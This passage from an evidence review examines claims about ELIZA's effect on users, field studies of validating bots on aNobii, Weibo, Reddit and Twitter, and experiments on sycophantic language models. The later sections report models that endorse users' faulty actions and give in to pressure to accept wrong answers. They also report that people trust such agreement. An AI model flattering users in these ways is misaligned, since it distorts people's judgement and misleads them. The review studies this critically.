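In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum distinguishes understanding a conversation from keeping it going, and proposes testing understanding by whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what they hear. ELIZA would fail this test because it discards nearly everything the user types. Weizenbaum also admits that one of the main aims so far had been to conceal the program's lack of understanding. A useful system would instead have to reveal what it had misunderstood so that the user could correct it.

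### Weizenbaum's stories

The claim that ELIZA captivated its users rests largely on Weizenbaum's own testimony. He gave it one sentence in his 1966 paper, writing that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of the Turing test and asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. He didn't report how many people tried the program, how many were hard to convince or what he had told them beforehand.

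The more famous story comes from Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary tried the program and asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum wrote that very short contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Popular histories still lead with the episode, including IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*.

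Weizenbaum was well placed to see these reactions, and there is no reason to doubt that they happened. But people remember and retell surprising reactions rather than dull ones. The stories don't show how common attachment was, how long it lasted or whether another program would have had the same effect. Few people at the time had ever typed a sentence to a machine and received one back, so some of the fascination may have been with the novelty of interactive computing rather than with what the program wrote.

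The secretary's request is also weak evidence of delusion. People want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later criticised the story for treating the secretary as foolish when she may have needed somewhere to express her feelings. The details also vary between tellings. In a version by the chatbot developer Richard Wallace, quoted on a Seton Hill University web page, the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the logs of her conversations. Someone who knew exactly what the program was could reasonably object to that.

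The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term "ELIZA effect", wrote in the 1980s that some people tried to trick ELIZA and expose it as a machine. Many more, she wrote, avoided questions that would confuse it, because they wanted to keep up the illusion that it could respond to them. They could hardly have done this without some idea of its limits.

### Does ELIZA pass for a person?

In a Turing test, an interrogator chats by text and tries to tell a human from a machine. This tests the boldest claim about ELIZA, that people mistake it for a person. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public version on a website for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* Each interrogator talked for up to five minutes with either another visitor or a program, then judged whether the partner was human. The analysis covered 4,730 conversations.

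Interrogators judged ELIZA to be human in 22% of its 171 games. They judged GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to be human in 20% of 79 games with its most successful prompt, and less often with its other prompts. They judged the best version of the newer GPT-4 to be human in 50% of its games, and real people in 66% of theirs.

ELIZA's much-noticed win over GPT-3.5 was by two percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance in samples of this size. Among people playing their first game, ELIZA scored 15% in 39 games and the same version of GPT-3.5 scored 26% in 19. These samples are also too small to be conclusive, but they don't support the popular story that ELIZA was especially good at fooling newcomers.

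*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder, three-party version of the test. The interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time and had to choose which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. They picked ELIZA over the real person in 23% of games and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in 21%. Both results were significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. The study included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak program, and they usually could.

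The near tie doesn't mean that ELIZA converses as well as GPT-4o, because programs do well on the test by sounding like an ordinary person online, and a polite, thorough assistant doesn't sound like one. GPT-4o had only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, plus some background information. In the same study, GPT-4.5 also had instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and interrogators chose it over the real person in 73% of games. Without the persona instructions, they chose it in 36%.

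In the 2025 study, many interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote that it was sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." A third was completely certain that they were talking to a typical confused person. A fourth noticed that ELIZA was not helping and reasoned that an AI wouldn't know how to be unhelpful. In the 2023 study, some interrogators thought the program was "too bad" to be a current AI. Jones and Bergen add that ELIZA lacked the wordiness and helpfulness typical of language models, and that its cautious replies avoided obvious factual mistakes.

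None of these people mentioned feeling understood. They mistook ELIZA for a person partly because it was unhelpful and unpleasant, which is nearly the opposite of validating. The DOCTOR script's curt lines may have helped, because by 2025 people had learned to expect politeness from a machine. In 1966 a rude reply would have made ELIZA less convincing.

People may also choose one option because they dislike the other. In one game from the 2025 study, the interrogator picked ELIZA as the human with 87% confidence and commented, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile." The hostile partner was apparently the real person. Preference data have the same weakness, since a rater may pick a response only because the other one seemed worse.

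Empty replies generally made a partner seem less human. In the 2023 study, interrogators who decided their partner was an AI often complained that it was boring and generic. In the 2025 study, one interrogator mistook a Llama language model for the human because it gave "specific answers instead of more vague answers".

Turing tests put ELIZA at a disadvantage, however. The interrogators were trying to detect a machine, whereas Weizenbaum's users wanted to talk about themselves. ELIZA also no longer had the role of therapist to excuse its ignorance, since "What does that suggest to you" is an evasive answer to a question about the weather. So a program that fails Turing tests could still comfort someone who knows it is a program.

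### Trials with people who had a problem

Three randomised trials tested ELIZA in a role closer to its original one. All three compared it with Manage Your Life Online (MYLO), a chatbot that the psychologist Warren Mansell developed at the University of Manchester. MYLO also replies mainly with questions, but it looks for key terms and themes in what the user types and asks questions meant to make the user notice conflicts between their goals. Its method comes from a form of psychotherapy.

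The most detailed results come from Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*. They recruited 112 people aged 51 to 90 through the University of the Third Age, an educational movement for retired people. All the participants had a problem that was causing them distress but no diagnosed mental health disorder. A computer assigned 53 of them to ELIZA and 59 to MYLO, another chatbot. The researchers gave both chatbots the same visual layout so that users would judge only the conversation, and suggested chatting for no more than 20 minutes. The analysis covered the 47 people in each group who completed every questionnaire.

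| Average score, from 0 to 10 | ELIZA | MYLO |
|---|---|---|
| Distress before the chat | 6.02 | 6.17 |
| Distress just after | 4.45 | 3.68 |
| Distress two weeks later | 4.23 | 3.21 |
| Helpfulness just after | 1.43 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness two weeks later | 1.91 | 3.23 |
| Willingness to use it again, just after | 2.45 | 4.21 |
| Problem resolved, two weeks later | 3.04 | 3.77 |

ELIZA users' distress fell by about a quarter after the chat, but they rated the program's helpfulness close to the bottom of the scale. If ELIZA had made them feel deeply understood, they would probably have rated it higher and been keener to use it again.

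The trial had no untreated group, so the fall in distress does not show that ELIZA worked. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery or regression to the mean could explain the improvement. People tend to join such a study when a problem is bothering them more than usual, so their distress would probably have eased anyway.

The trial's standard questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress over the previous week also supports this caution. In the ELIZA group, the average total fell from 28.51 before the chat to 20.64 just after it. Participants had only 24 hours to start the chat after receiving their login details, so the two questionnaires covered nearly the same week. A quarter of an hour with a chatbot couldn't change how that week had gone, so much of the fall must reflect how people answered the second time, perhaps because their mood had improved or they were less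 inclined to dwell on their symptoms. The same could be true of the distress scores.

Even a comparison with an untreated group would not show whether ELIZA's replies helped. Users spent an average of 15 minutes describing their problem to ELIZA, and putting a problem into words may help no matter who or what replies. To measure the effect of the replies, researchers would need a third group who typed their problems into a box that never answered.

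The comparison between the chatbots is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to them. MYLO's users rated it significantly more helpful than ELIZA's users rated ELIZA, by about 0.6 standard deviations just after the chat, and were more willing to use it again. They spent 24 minutes with it on average, compared with 15 for ELIZA's users. The difference in distress was not significant just after the chat and only borderline significant two weeks later. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they had resolved their problems, or in depression, anxiety or stress. The trial was smaller than planned and could have missed modest differences.

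Bennion and colleagues summarise two earlier trials with students that had similar results. In a 2014 pilot by Gaffney and colleagues with 48 students, participants rated MYLO more helpful and reported more progress with their problems. A 2018 trial by Bird and colleagues with 213 students also found MYLO more helpful, but found no difference in progress. Neither trial found a difference in depression, anxiety or stress. Mansell, who developed MYLO, was an author of both, but his involvement is unlikely to explain the helpfulness ratings, because the 2020 trial came from a different university and had the same result.

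In all three trials, people preferred the chatbot with the more tailored questions, even though it had no clear advantage in solving their problems. This fits the experiments in which specific replies made a chatbot seem more human and more present. But MYLO differed from ELIZA in its therapeutic method as well as its tailoring, and the trials can't separate the effects of the two. The trials also show how usage statistics could mislead a company about people's enthusiasm. Fifty of the 53 people assigned to ELIZA completed the session, but their ratings show that they were mostly being cooperative.

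### What remains of the ELIZA effect

In the popular story, people take ELIZA for a human, feel that it understands them, grow attached to it and are helped by it. The Turing tests are evidence against the first claim, at least for people who are watching for a machine. The trials provide no good evidence that ELIZA helps people, and its low scores for helpfulness and repeat use make widespread attachment unlikely after a single session. Participants in these studies were not asked whether they felt understood or whether they trusted the program, so the claim that people feel understood, which is the closest to Weizenbaum's own theory, remains untested.

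The studies also can't prove Weizenbaum wrong about the 1960s, because their participants had higher standards than someone at a typewriter terminal in 1966. The older adults in the 2020 trial had seen decades of interactive software, and the interrogators in 2025 had probably used a language model. But modern chatbots don't fully explain ELIZA's poor ratings, because the older adults gave theirs more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

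To test the effect properly, a researcher would give all users the same ELIZA replies, tell some that a therapist was typing and others that a simple program was, and ask both groups how well understood they felt. If Weizenbaum was right that users supply the understanding themselves, those told it was a therapist should report feeling much better understood.

ELIZA helps show what raters reward because its replies were empty but offered little affirmation. It mostly echoed users' words and prompted them to go on, and they scored it below two out of ten for helpfulness, which suggests that people don't like empty replies as such. The flattering computers in the laboratory experiments were just as uninformative, but people liked them. Language models can write far more fluent praise than anything in the DOCTOR script, so ELIZA's poor ratings don't guarantee that people will mark down an empty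 reply that also tells them they were right.

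## Field studies of bots on social networks

Participants in the ELIZA trials knew they were in a study, and most finished their session with a program they rated poorly. On social networks, researchers can observe people who have not signed up for a study. Four studies of this kind help show whether empty or generic gestures, from a silent visit to an award with a stock compliment, change what people do. Some people responded to the account behind the gesture, but their wider habits barely changed.

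| Network and period | Gesture | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| aNobii, 2010–2012 | An account with an empty profile opened people's pages | Periods with and without visits | People wrote to the account after its visits and almost stopped when the visits did |
| Weibo, January 2024 | The platform's own bot commented on posts | Posts without a bot comment | Other users commented and liked more, but authors did not post more |
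| Reddit, 2025–2026 | An account gave an award with stock praise or a lottery message | Similar posts with no award | Some recipients sent thanks, but none of the awards raised activity |
| Twitter, early 2023 | A bot commented on a tweet and suggested following a news outlet | Users who got no replies | Users followed slightly more news accounts |

### Visits from an empty profile

The gesture with the least content was a profile visit, made by an account called lajello on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014) explain in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* that their experiment began by accident. Since September 2009 they had been running a crawler, a program that opens profile pages and copies the data. Only members could see some pages, so the crawler logged in as lajello, a blank account. In July 2010 the site began recording visits in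 a private guestbook, which showed each member the last 30 visitors to their page. From then on, members across the network saw a visit from lajello about twice a month.

Users started writing to the bot, lajello. By the end of the study, it had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 users and more than 200 private messages. As of December 2011, only one member of the network, a well-known writer, had received messages from more people.

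The visits almost certainly caused the messages, which came in bursts after each round and soon died down. After 15 rounds, the researchers paused the crawler from mid-February to September 2011, and hardly anyone wrote during that time. When the visits resumed, people wrote at the same pace as before. Still, fewer than one in a hundred of the network's members, who numbered about 180,000 by November 2011, ever wrote to lajello.

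Why users wrote to lajello is less clear. On a site where people display their books, some may have taken a visit as a compliment and responded to the attention. Curiosity is at least as good an explanation. The first messages were warm welcomes, but people soon began asking why a stranger with an empty profile kept coming back, and several said they felt watched. Many thought lajello was a person, so some may simply have been returning the visit out of courtesy.

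The tone of the messages doesn't show whether users wrote out of pleasure or curiosity. Three of the researchers labelled every message, and on average they rated 59% positive and 16% negative, but a polite person who wants to know who has been looking at their page will probably start with a friendly greeting. Users also set up seven discussion groups about lajello, largely to debate who it was, and some created blank accounts to imitate it, which suggests that the mystery was a large part of the appeal.

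Researchers could test this by making the same visits from an account with an ordinary profile, including a name, a photograph and a shelf of novels. If people wrote to lajello because they enjoyed the attention, they should write to this account at least as often. If they wrote to find out who lajello was, they should write to this account less, because its profile would answer most of their questions.

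### When the account made suggestions

In November 2011 Aiello and colleagues tested whether lajello could persuade people as well as attract them. Overnight it posted about 3,000 messages on Italian users' pages, each suggesting a particular member to add as a contact. Over the next 36 hours, 361 users made at least one new connection, and 52% of them followed lajello's suggestion.

The 52% excludes people who made no new connection. About 188 people followed the suggestion (52% of 361), or 6% of the roughly 3,000 recommendations. The true rate might have been higher, because administrators soon suspended the account and deleted its messages, so some users may never have seen theirs.

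The quality of the suggestions mattered, and few people followed an unknown account's advice when it had no basis. An algorithm chose some of the suggested contacts by looking at shared friends, groups and books, and the researchers picked others at random. Two of the five equal-sized groups of messages contained only random suggestions. These two groups produced 11% of the successes, or about 21 people out of 1,200. That is a success rate of less than 2%, compared with about 9% in the other three groups.

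Even the 9% may overstate lajello's influence. The researchers trained the algorithm to predict which connections people would form anyway, and they had no control group of users for whom it chose a contact but sent no message. Some users might have added the same person unprompted, though probably not many within 36 hours.

Users who had previously written to lajello were more likely to follow the algorithm's suggestions than users who had not. Aiello and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a popular account can be influential even if it is untrustworthy. But these users had chosen to write to a stranger, and people who do that are probably also quicker to add new contacts. To show that lajello's popularity made the difference, the researchers would have needed to choose at random who received visits.

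### Comments that draw in other people

CommentRobot, a bot run by the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo, uses a language model to write public comments, mostly on posts that tag it. It had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025, according to *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), a study of how users react to it. Many of its comments validate users but say little. When a user wrote that they were nervous about an exam, it replied, "Keep it up! I will pray for you," and when another said that life is too short, it agreed.

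Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025) measured the effect of these comments in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, using over 106,000 posts that 64,000 users wrote in January 2024. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher. Gao and colleagues found that a bot comment mainly encouraged the users who received one to write more posts involving the bot, and did not make them more active overall.

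The extra likes and comments came from observers, not from the person the bot had addressed. Lysyakov told INFORMS that people often then talked to each other rather than to the bot. A comment may help because people don't like to be the first to speak. It could also lead Weibo's software to show the post to more people, in which case the increase would have little to do with how anyone felt about the comment.

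Simply comparing posts with and without bot comments could also mislead, because the bot did not choose posts at random. Gao put the bot's response rate at about 40% in Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025). The bot was much more likely to answer people who just asked for a comment than people who asked a question or shared a feeling. The researchers adjusted for the type of post and many other differences. They also compared posts by the same user with and without a bot comment, and found slightly larger effects.

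Their other check was an instrumental-variable analysis, which uses something that changes the chance of a bot comment but has no other effect on a post's popularity. One instrument was the number of other posts that tagged the bot within 60 seconds of a given post. The bot has limited capacity, so each post is less likely to get a comment when many people tag the bot at once. Other people's requests should not otherwise change how many people like the post. If posts made at busy moments are less popular, the missing bot comments are a plausible cause.

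The analysis supports the direction of the effect, but its estimate of the size is implausibly large. An extra 100 competing requests lowered the chance of a bot comment by about four percentage points, and the estimates imply that it also lowered likes by roughly 15%. If the missing comments caused that whole drop, one bot comment would multiply a post's likes about fiftyfold. More likely, busy periods also hurt posts in other ways, for example because more posts compete for the same readers. Adding a second instrument, whether the post's author had interacted with the bot before, still gave about a ninefold increase. The 11% and 23% figures are much more plausible, and they match the simpler comparisons.

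An online experiment avoids the problem of how the bot chose its posts, because the researchers randomly assigned 348 active Weibo users to see posts with no comment, a comment from a person or a comment from the bot. Participants rated how likely they were to like the post or comment on it. Both kinds of comment raised these ratings, with no significant difference between the bot and the person. Weibo's feed could not have affected this result. However, participants reported only what they expected to do, and people can easily overestimate how often they would join a conversation.

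The bot's comments also did better when they were relevant to the post and when they contained social cues, meaning an opinion or emotional support. But a comment counted as relevant if it addressed the post directly and gave a meaningful response, so it didn't have to be specific. "Keep it up! I will pray for you" arguably meets that standard as a reply to someone with an exam, but it would also suit someone with a job interview or a driving test. The finding therefore doesn't show that people prefer a tailored comment to generic sympathy.

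### Stock praise and later activity

The Reddit experiment comes closest of the four to directly testing low-content validation, because everyone in a group received the same sentence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to fairly inexperienced users of 12 general-interest forums between April 2025 and January 2026. Each award was a public badge that cost the researchers a dollar and came with a short private message.

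The message began with either "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop". It then gave one of four reasons for the award. Three were compliments, on the user's reasoning and logic, their emotional tone and empathy, or their moral intuition and integrity. The fourth was that the post had won the account's lottery. Every message ended with "Keep it up!" The eight versions and a control group without awards made nine groups of 263 to 275 posts or comments each.

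The compliments were flattery because the researchers assigned them at random. Someone who had written a cold but logical answer could be praised for their empathy. The lottery message is a useful comparison because it came with the same badge but contained no judgement of the user's work.

Over the next 12 hours, none of the awards made recipients write more often or at greater length than the control group. Recipients of a lottery award from the bot wrote fewer and shorter contributions, in a less positive tone. They may have seen the award as spam because the account identified itself as a bot and said the award was random.

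The drop could also be chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct their results for the number of comparisons, but after the surprising results they reported uncorrected p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the award had no effect. For the total length of contributions, it was 0.009. With eight awards compared with the control group, the planned correction would have required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The evidence that bot lotteries discourage people is therefore suggestive at best.

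The most positive result calls for the same caution. After a human-looking account praised someone's integrity, other users voted more on that person's later contributions, but Oda and colleagues note that this effect disappears under stricter tests. Each group had about 270 posts or comments, so the experiment could also have missed benefits smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

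Many recipients clearly read the message, because they wrote back, usually to thank the sender. They replied significantly more often to the human-looking account than to the bot. When the account looked human, they also replied more often to praise for their logic or integrity than to the lottery message. Praise for their empathy showed a similar pattern that was not quite statistically significant. Stock praise could therefore start a conversation without making people contribute more to the site.

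An earlier Reddit experiment had a different result. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, researchers anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 users. Recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, especially if they were new to the site. An earlier conference version by Burtch, He and colleagues (2019), *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty*, reported that the award raised the probability of posting by 6.6% and the length of posts by 95.3%, and that recipients' new posts resembled the one that had won the award.

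Oda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The earlier study had larger groups, and Reddit has since replaced its award system with a more commercial one. Users may also have taken a named award with a message as an invitation to chat rather than recognition. If so, the award with less information had the greater effect. The recipient of an anonymous award can assume that a reader admired their post, whereas a message about a lottery rules that out. Weizenbaum similarly thought that ELIZA's users supplied most of the meaning themselves. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same award today with and without a message.

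### Friendly replies with a request attached

*Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) describes a Twitter experiment that tested whether a friendly reply could get people to follow the news. The researchers selected 28,457 American users who tweeted about sports, entertainment or lifestyle, and randomly assigned them to a control group or to receive replies from bots with either male or female names and photographs. The 28 bots' profiles stated that university researchers ran the accounts.

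For two weeks in early 2023, the bots replied to each user at most once a day. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote a comment on the user's tweet, such as "He's the best player in the league" for a tweet about a baseball pitcher. The rest of the reply was fixed text, with a link to a relevant section of a news site and a suggestion to follow the outlet. The comments were on topic, but many would have fit thousands of other tweets.

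The bots sent 28,211 replies and received 241 in return, which is less than 1%. Users who got replies from the female bots followed an average of 0.75 more news accounts than the control group, and those who got them from the male bots followed 0.69 more. Before the experiment, the average user followed about 14. The female bots also raised likes of news content by 0.04 standard deviations. This increase occurred only among people who had already been tweeting about politics. Neither kind of bot had a significant effect on sharing news, posting about politics or liking political posts.

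Even the small increase in following is uncertain. Twitter's data on followed accounts were incomplete, so Askari and colleagues could include only 11,254 users in this analysis. Many users never received a reply, because they did not tweet about the chosen topics during those two weeks. To estimate the effect on those who received one, the researchers gave some users more weight so that the groups matched on followers, activity and similar measures. This comparison is weaker than one between the original random groups, because the users who received replies may still have differed in other ways.

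The experiment also can't show whether the friendly comment helped, because every reply contained the comment, the link and the suggestion. The bots had asked users to follow a news account, so users who did may have responded to that request and ignored the remark about the pitcher. Askari and colleagues think a stronger model might have had larger effects. Testing whether better comments were the reason would require a new experiment that varies only the comment and keeps the link and suggestion the same.

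### Engagement without a measure of trust

None of the four studies measured trust, which is different from engagement. Aiello and colleagues discuss trust at length, but they assumed that lajello was untrustworthy because its profile was empty, and never asked users what they thought. The count of 2,435 messages includes complaints from people who felt spied on. After lajello made its suggestions, 102 people joined a group defending it and 72 joined one opposing it. A ranking of members by messages received would have placed lajello 28th on the site, with its critics' messages counting towards that rank.

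The CommentRobot study measured likes, comments and posting, and its experiment measured intentions to engage. Gao raised the question of trust with Gies College of Business, and worried that people might believe a bot that is right 99 times in 100 and miss its one mistake. The concern is reasonable, but more likes on a post don't show that anyone believed the bot's comment. The private replies on Reddit show that people were grateful, or at least polite. Askari and colleagues measured behaviour on Twitter and say they cannot tell whether political attitudes changed.

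Field experiments can measure trust if researchers also survey the participants. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, researchers encouraged people to follow news accounts, which increased their knowledge of current affairs and their trust in news and journalists. Those accounts supplied information, so the result doesn't show that empty affirmation builds trust. But researchers could similarly survey people who received the Reddit awards, asking how much they would value the account's opinion of their next post and whether they thought it had read the last one.

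## Experiments that vary how validating a language model is

The field studies did not measure trust, but experiments with language models often do. Researchers instruct one model to behave in several ways, assign people to a version at random and question them afterwards. In most of these experiments, people put more trust in a model that took their side than in one that told them they were wrong. There is much less evidence that extra validation makes people trust a model more than an ordinary chatbot, which already sides with its users most of the time.

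### How often ordinary models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) first measured how validating existing models are. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had judged that they had. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

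The researchers then calculated how often the models approved of what the user had done, counting only replies that explicitly took a side:

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

The paper's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. Cheng and colleagues list each model's rate in their preprint. On the advice requests, people approved in 39% of the replies that took a side, while the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%. That gap is 48 percentage points, or a relative increase of more than 120%.

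On the forum posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, so a relative increase would be meaningless. For the harmful acts, the models averaged 47%, with no human replies for comparison. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which is probably where the headline figure comes from.

The endorsement rate also excludes replies that took no explicit side, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests and 68% of the human ones. Cheng and colleagues excluded them because their annotators could not reliably distinguish implicit approval from neutrality. Many of the excluded replies answered the question without judging the action. GPT-5 explicitly approved of the action in 39% of all its replies and people in 12% of theirs, but two of the smaller models, Qwen and Mistral-7B,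 approved about as rarely as people did. The human replies were top-rated Reddit comments and newspaper-style advice columns, whose writers may be blunter than a friend would be. Most models are more approving than these advisers, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which replies are counted.

### Endorsement and disapproval

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how endorsement affects users. In two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, the poster told his family that his wife was six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage, and the sister-in-law found out at Christmas. Participants read either a reply saying that the poster had done nothing wrong or one saying that the poster was at fault. GPT-4o wrote the approving replies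 on its own, and the researchers then had it write disapproving versions in the same style, using arguments from the forum's users.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate, so the main difference was whether the model endorsed what the user had done.

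The table compares people who received endorsement with people who received disapproval. The first column covers the imagined-dispute experiment that also varied tone.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Judged quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
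| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Endorsement changed people's view of the dispute more than their view of the model. The gain in trust was modest (less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 7 in the live chats), but it appeared for both kinds of trust and in both designs. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an endorsement.

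The effect on people's judgement was smaller when the conflict was their own, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about it. The effects on trust and on willingness to return were at least as large, so the trust result is unlikely to be an artefact of asking people to imagine someone else's conflict.

The disapproving model was a poor adviser, however. In the live chats it called the user's behaviour unacceptable whatever had happened. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so in some of them the user was probably right and the model wrong. Neither version could suggest doing anything unless the user asked about it. Someone told for eight rounds that they behaved badly, with no advice on what to do next, has good reason to rate the model poorly. The specific advice about Dana is very different, because it supports the complaint and criticises only the email.

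Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, so their results don't show whether people trusted the endorsing model more because it took their side or trusted the other model less because it didn't. When they tried neutral replies, people often mistook mere acknowledgement for approval.

### A comparison with ordinary chatbots

Hall and Hart published an experiment with 438 people in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. They ask in the title whether AI encourages lax thinking or "the human preference for validation" makes it that way. The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026) describes the design in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each participant picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular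 model without special instructions.

People who talked to the validating bot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging bot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary model had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

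The learning result is weaker than it sounds because it relies on participants' own reports of how much they learned. Long, detailed messages could reflect careful thought, but someone who disagrees with a chatbot also has to write more to defend themselves. Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision about their relationship. Participants had only one conversation, so people might still come to value the challenging bot after a few weeks of useful objections, or they might stop using it.

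Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made finer distinctions by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The baseline had no such instructions. The mildly sycophantic version was told to acknowledge the user's view before gently raising concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

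The instructions had a large effect on the model's answers. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept wrong answers to questions with known answers. The objective version was right 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. In a separate test of opinions, the baseline agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time.

Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and 198 others to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. With about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed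 a small benefit from extra agreement. But a model that accepted falsehoods under almost any pressure was not clearly more trusted than one that gave way much less.

These results suggest that people penalise a model for challenging them more than they reward it for extra validation. Ordinary models may already be close to the point where more agreement makes little difference. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue conversations from the live-chat experiment without special instructions, both models approved of users' actions about as often as the endorsing version had. The comparison is imperfect because the conversations still contained the experimental models' replies, which could have influenced the new ones.

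Raters who merely dislike being contradicted can damage training as much as raters who enjoy agreement, because they will still choose an agreeable reply over a challenging one.

The penalty did not reflect worse help. In the email task, participants first wrote a complaint to a shop or a property manager without assistance, then revised it after at least two rounds of feedback. An automated judge scored the drafts without knowing which version had given the feedback. People expanded their emails more after feedback from the objective version than from the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The objective version's accuracy under pressure may therefore matter little when the job is to improve a short email. On the policy questions, people were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinion with the objective version than with the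 baseline, but no more likely to change it. Whether this is a benefit depends on how well founded the opinion was.

### Tone and endorsement

A friendlier tone might make a challenge easier to accept. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the imagined-dispute experiment by having GPT-4o write every endorsing and disapproving reply in two styles, one neutral and machine-like, the other warm and casual, as if from a close friend. The warm versions used phrases such as "Hey there". The resulting four groups let the researchers separate the effect of tone from that of endorsement.

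When the model endorsed people's side of the dispute, they became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. This happened even when the model's tone was neutral, and tone made no significant difference.

The effect of endorsement on trust in the model's integrity depended on tone. In a neutral tone, endorsement raised trust by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The analysis estimated that this effect was 0.57 points smaller in a warm tone (the interaction), so endorsement then raised trust by only 0.04 points. The average difference across both tones was 0.29, about halfway between the two effects, which is consistent with this estimate.

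The preprint's estimates help explain why. The interaction is slightly larger there, at −0.63, and a warm tone by itself raised trust in the integrity of a disapproving reply by an estimated 0.41 points.

| Reply | Trust in integrity, compared with neutral disapproval |
|---|---|
| Disapproval in a neutral tone | 0 |
| Endorsement in a neutral tone | +0.61 |
| Disapproval in a warm tone | +0.41 |
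| Endorsement in a warm tone | 0.61 + 0.41 − 0.63 = +0.39 |

On these estimates, a model could earn trust in its integrity by endorsing the user or by being warm, but doing both added nothing. The published interaction is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −1.14 to about zero, so the true effect of warmth could be much smaller. Cheng and colleagues found no significant interaction for judged quality or trust in competence, so they have no firm evidence that a warm tone closes the gap on those measures.

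*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports a similar pattern from an experiment that varied friendliness and agreement separately. Agreeing with users increased their trust in an unfriendly chatbot, but it made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered their trust in it. Two experiments with different tasks thus suggest that the effects of friendliness and agreement on trust do not simply add together, and that people may become suspicious of a source that offers both.

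The results suggest that endorsement, rather than warmth, harms people's judgement, and that endorsement can raise trust even without warmth. They also offer some hope for replies that disagree in a kind tone, like the advice about Dana. However, wording is harder to control in a trained model than in an experiment. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) found in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* that models trained to sound warmer also became more likely to validate false beliefs.

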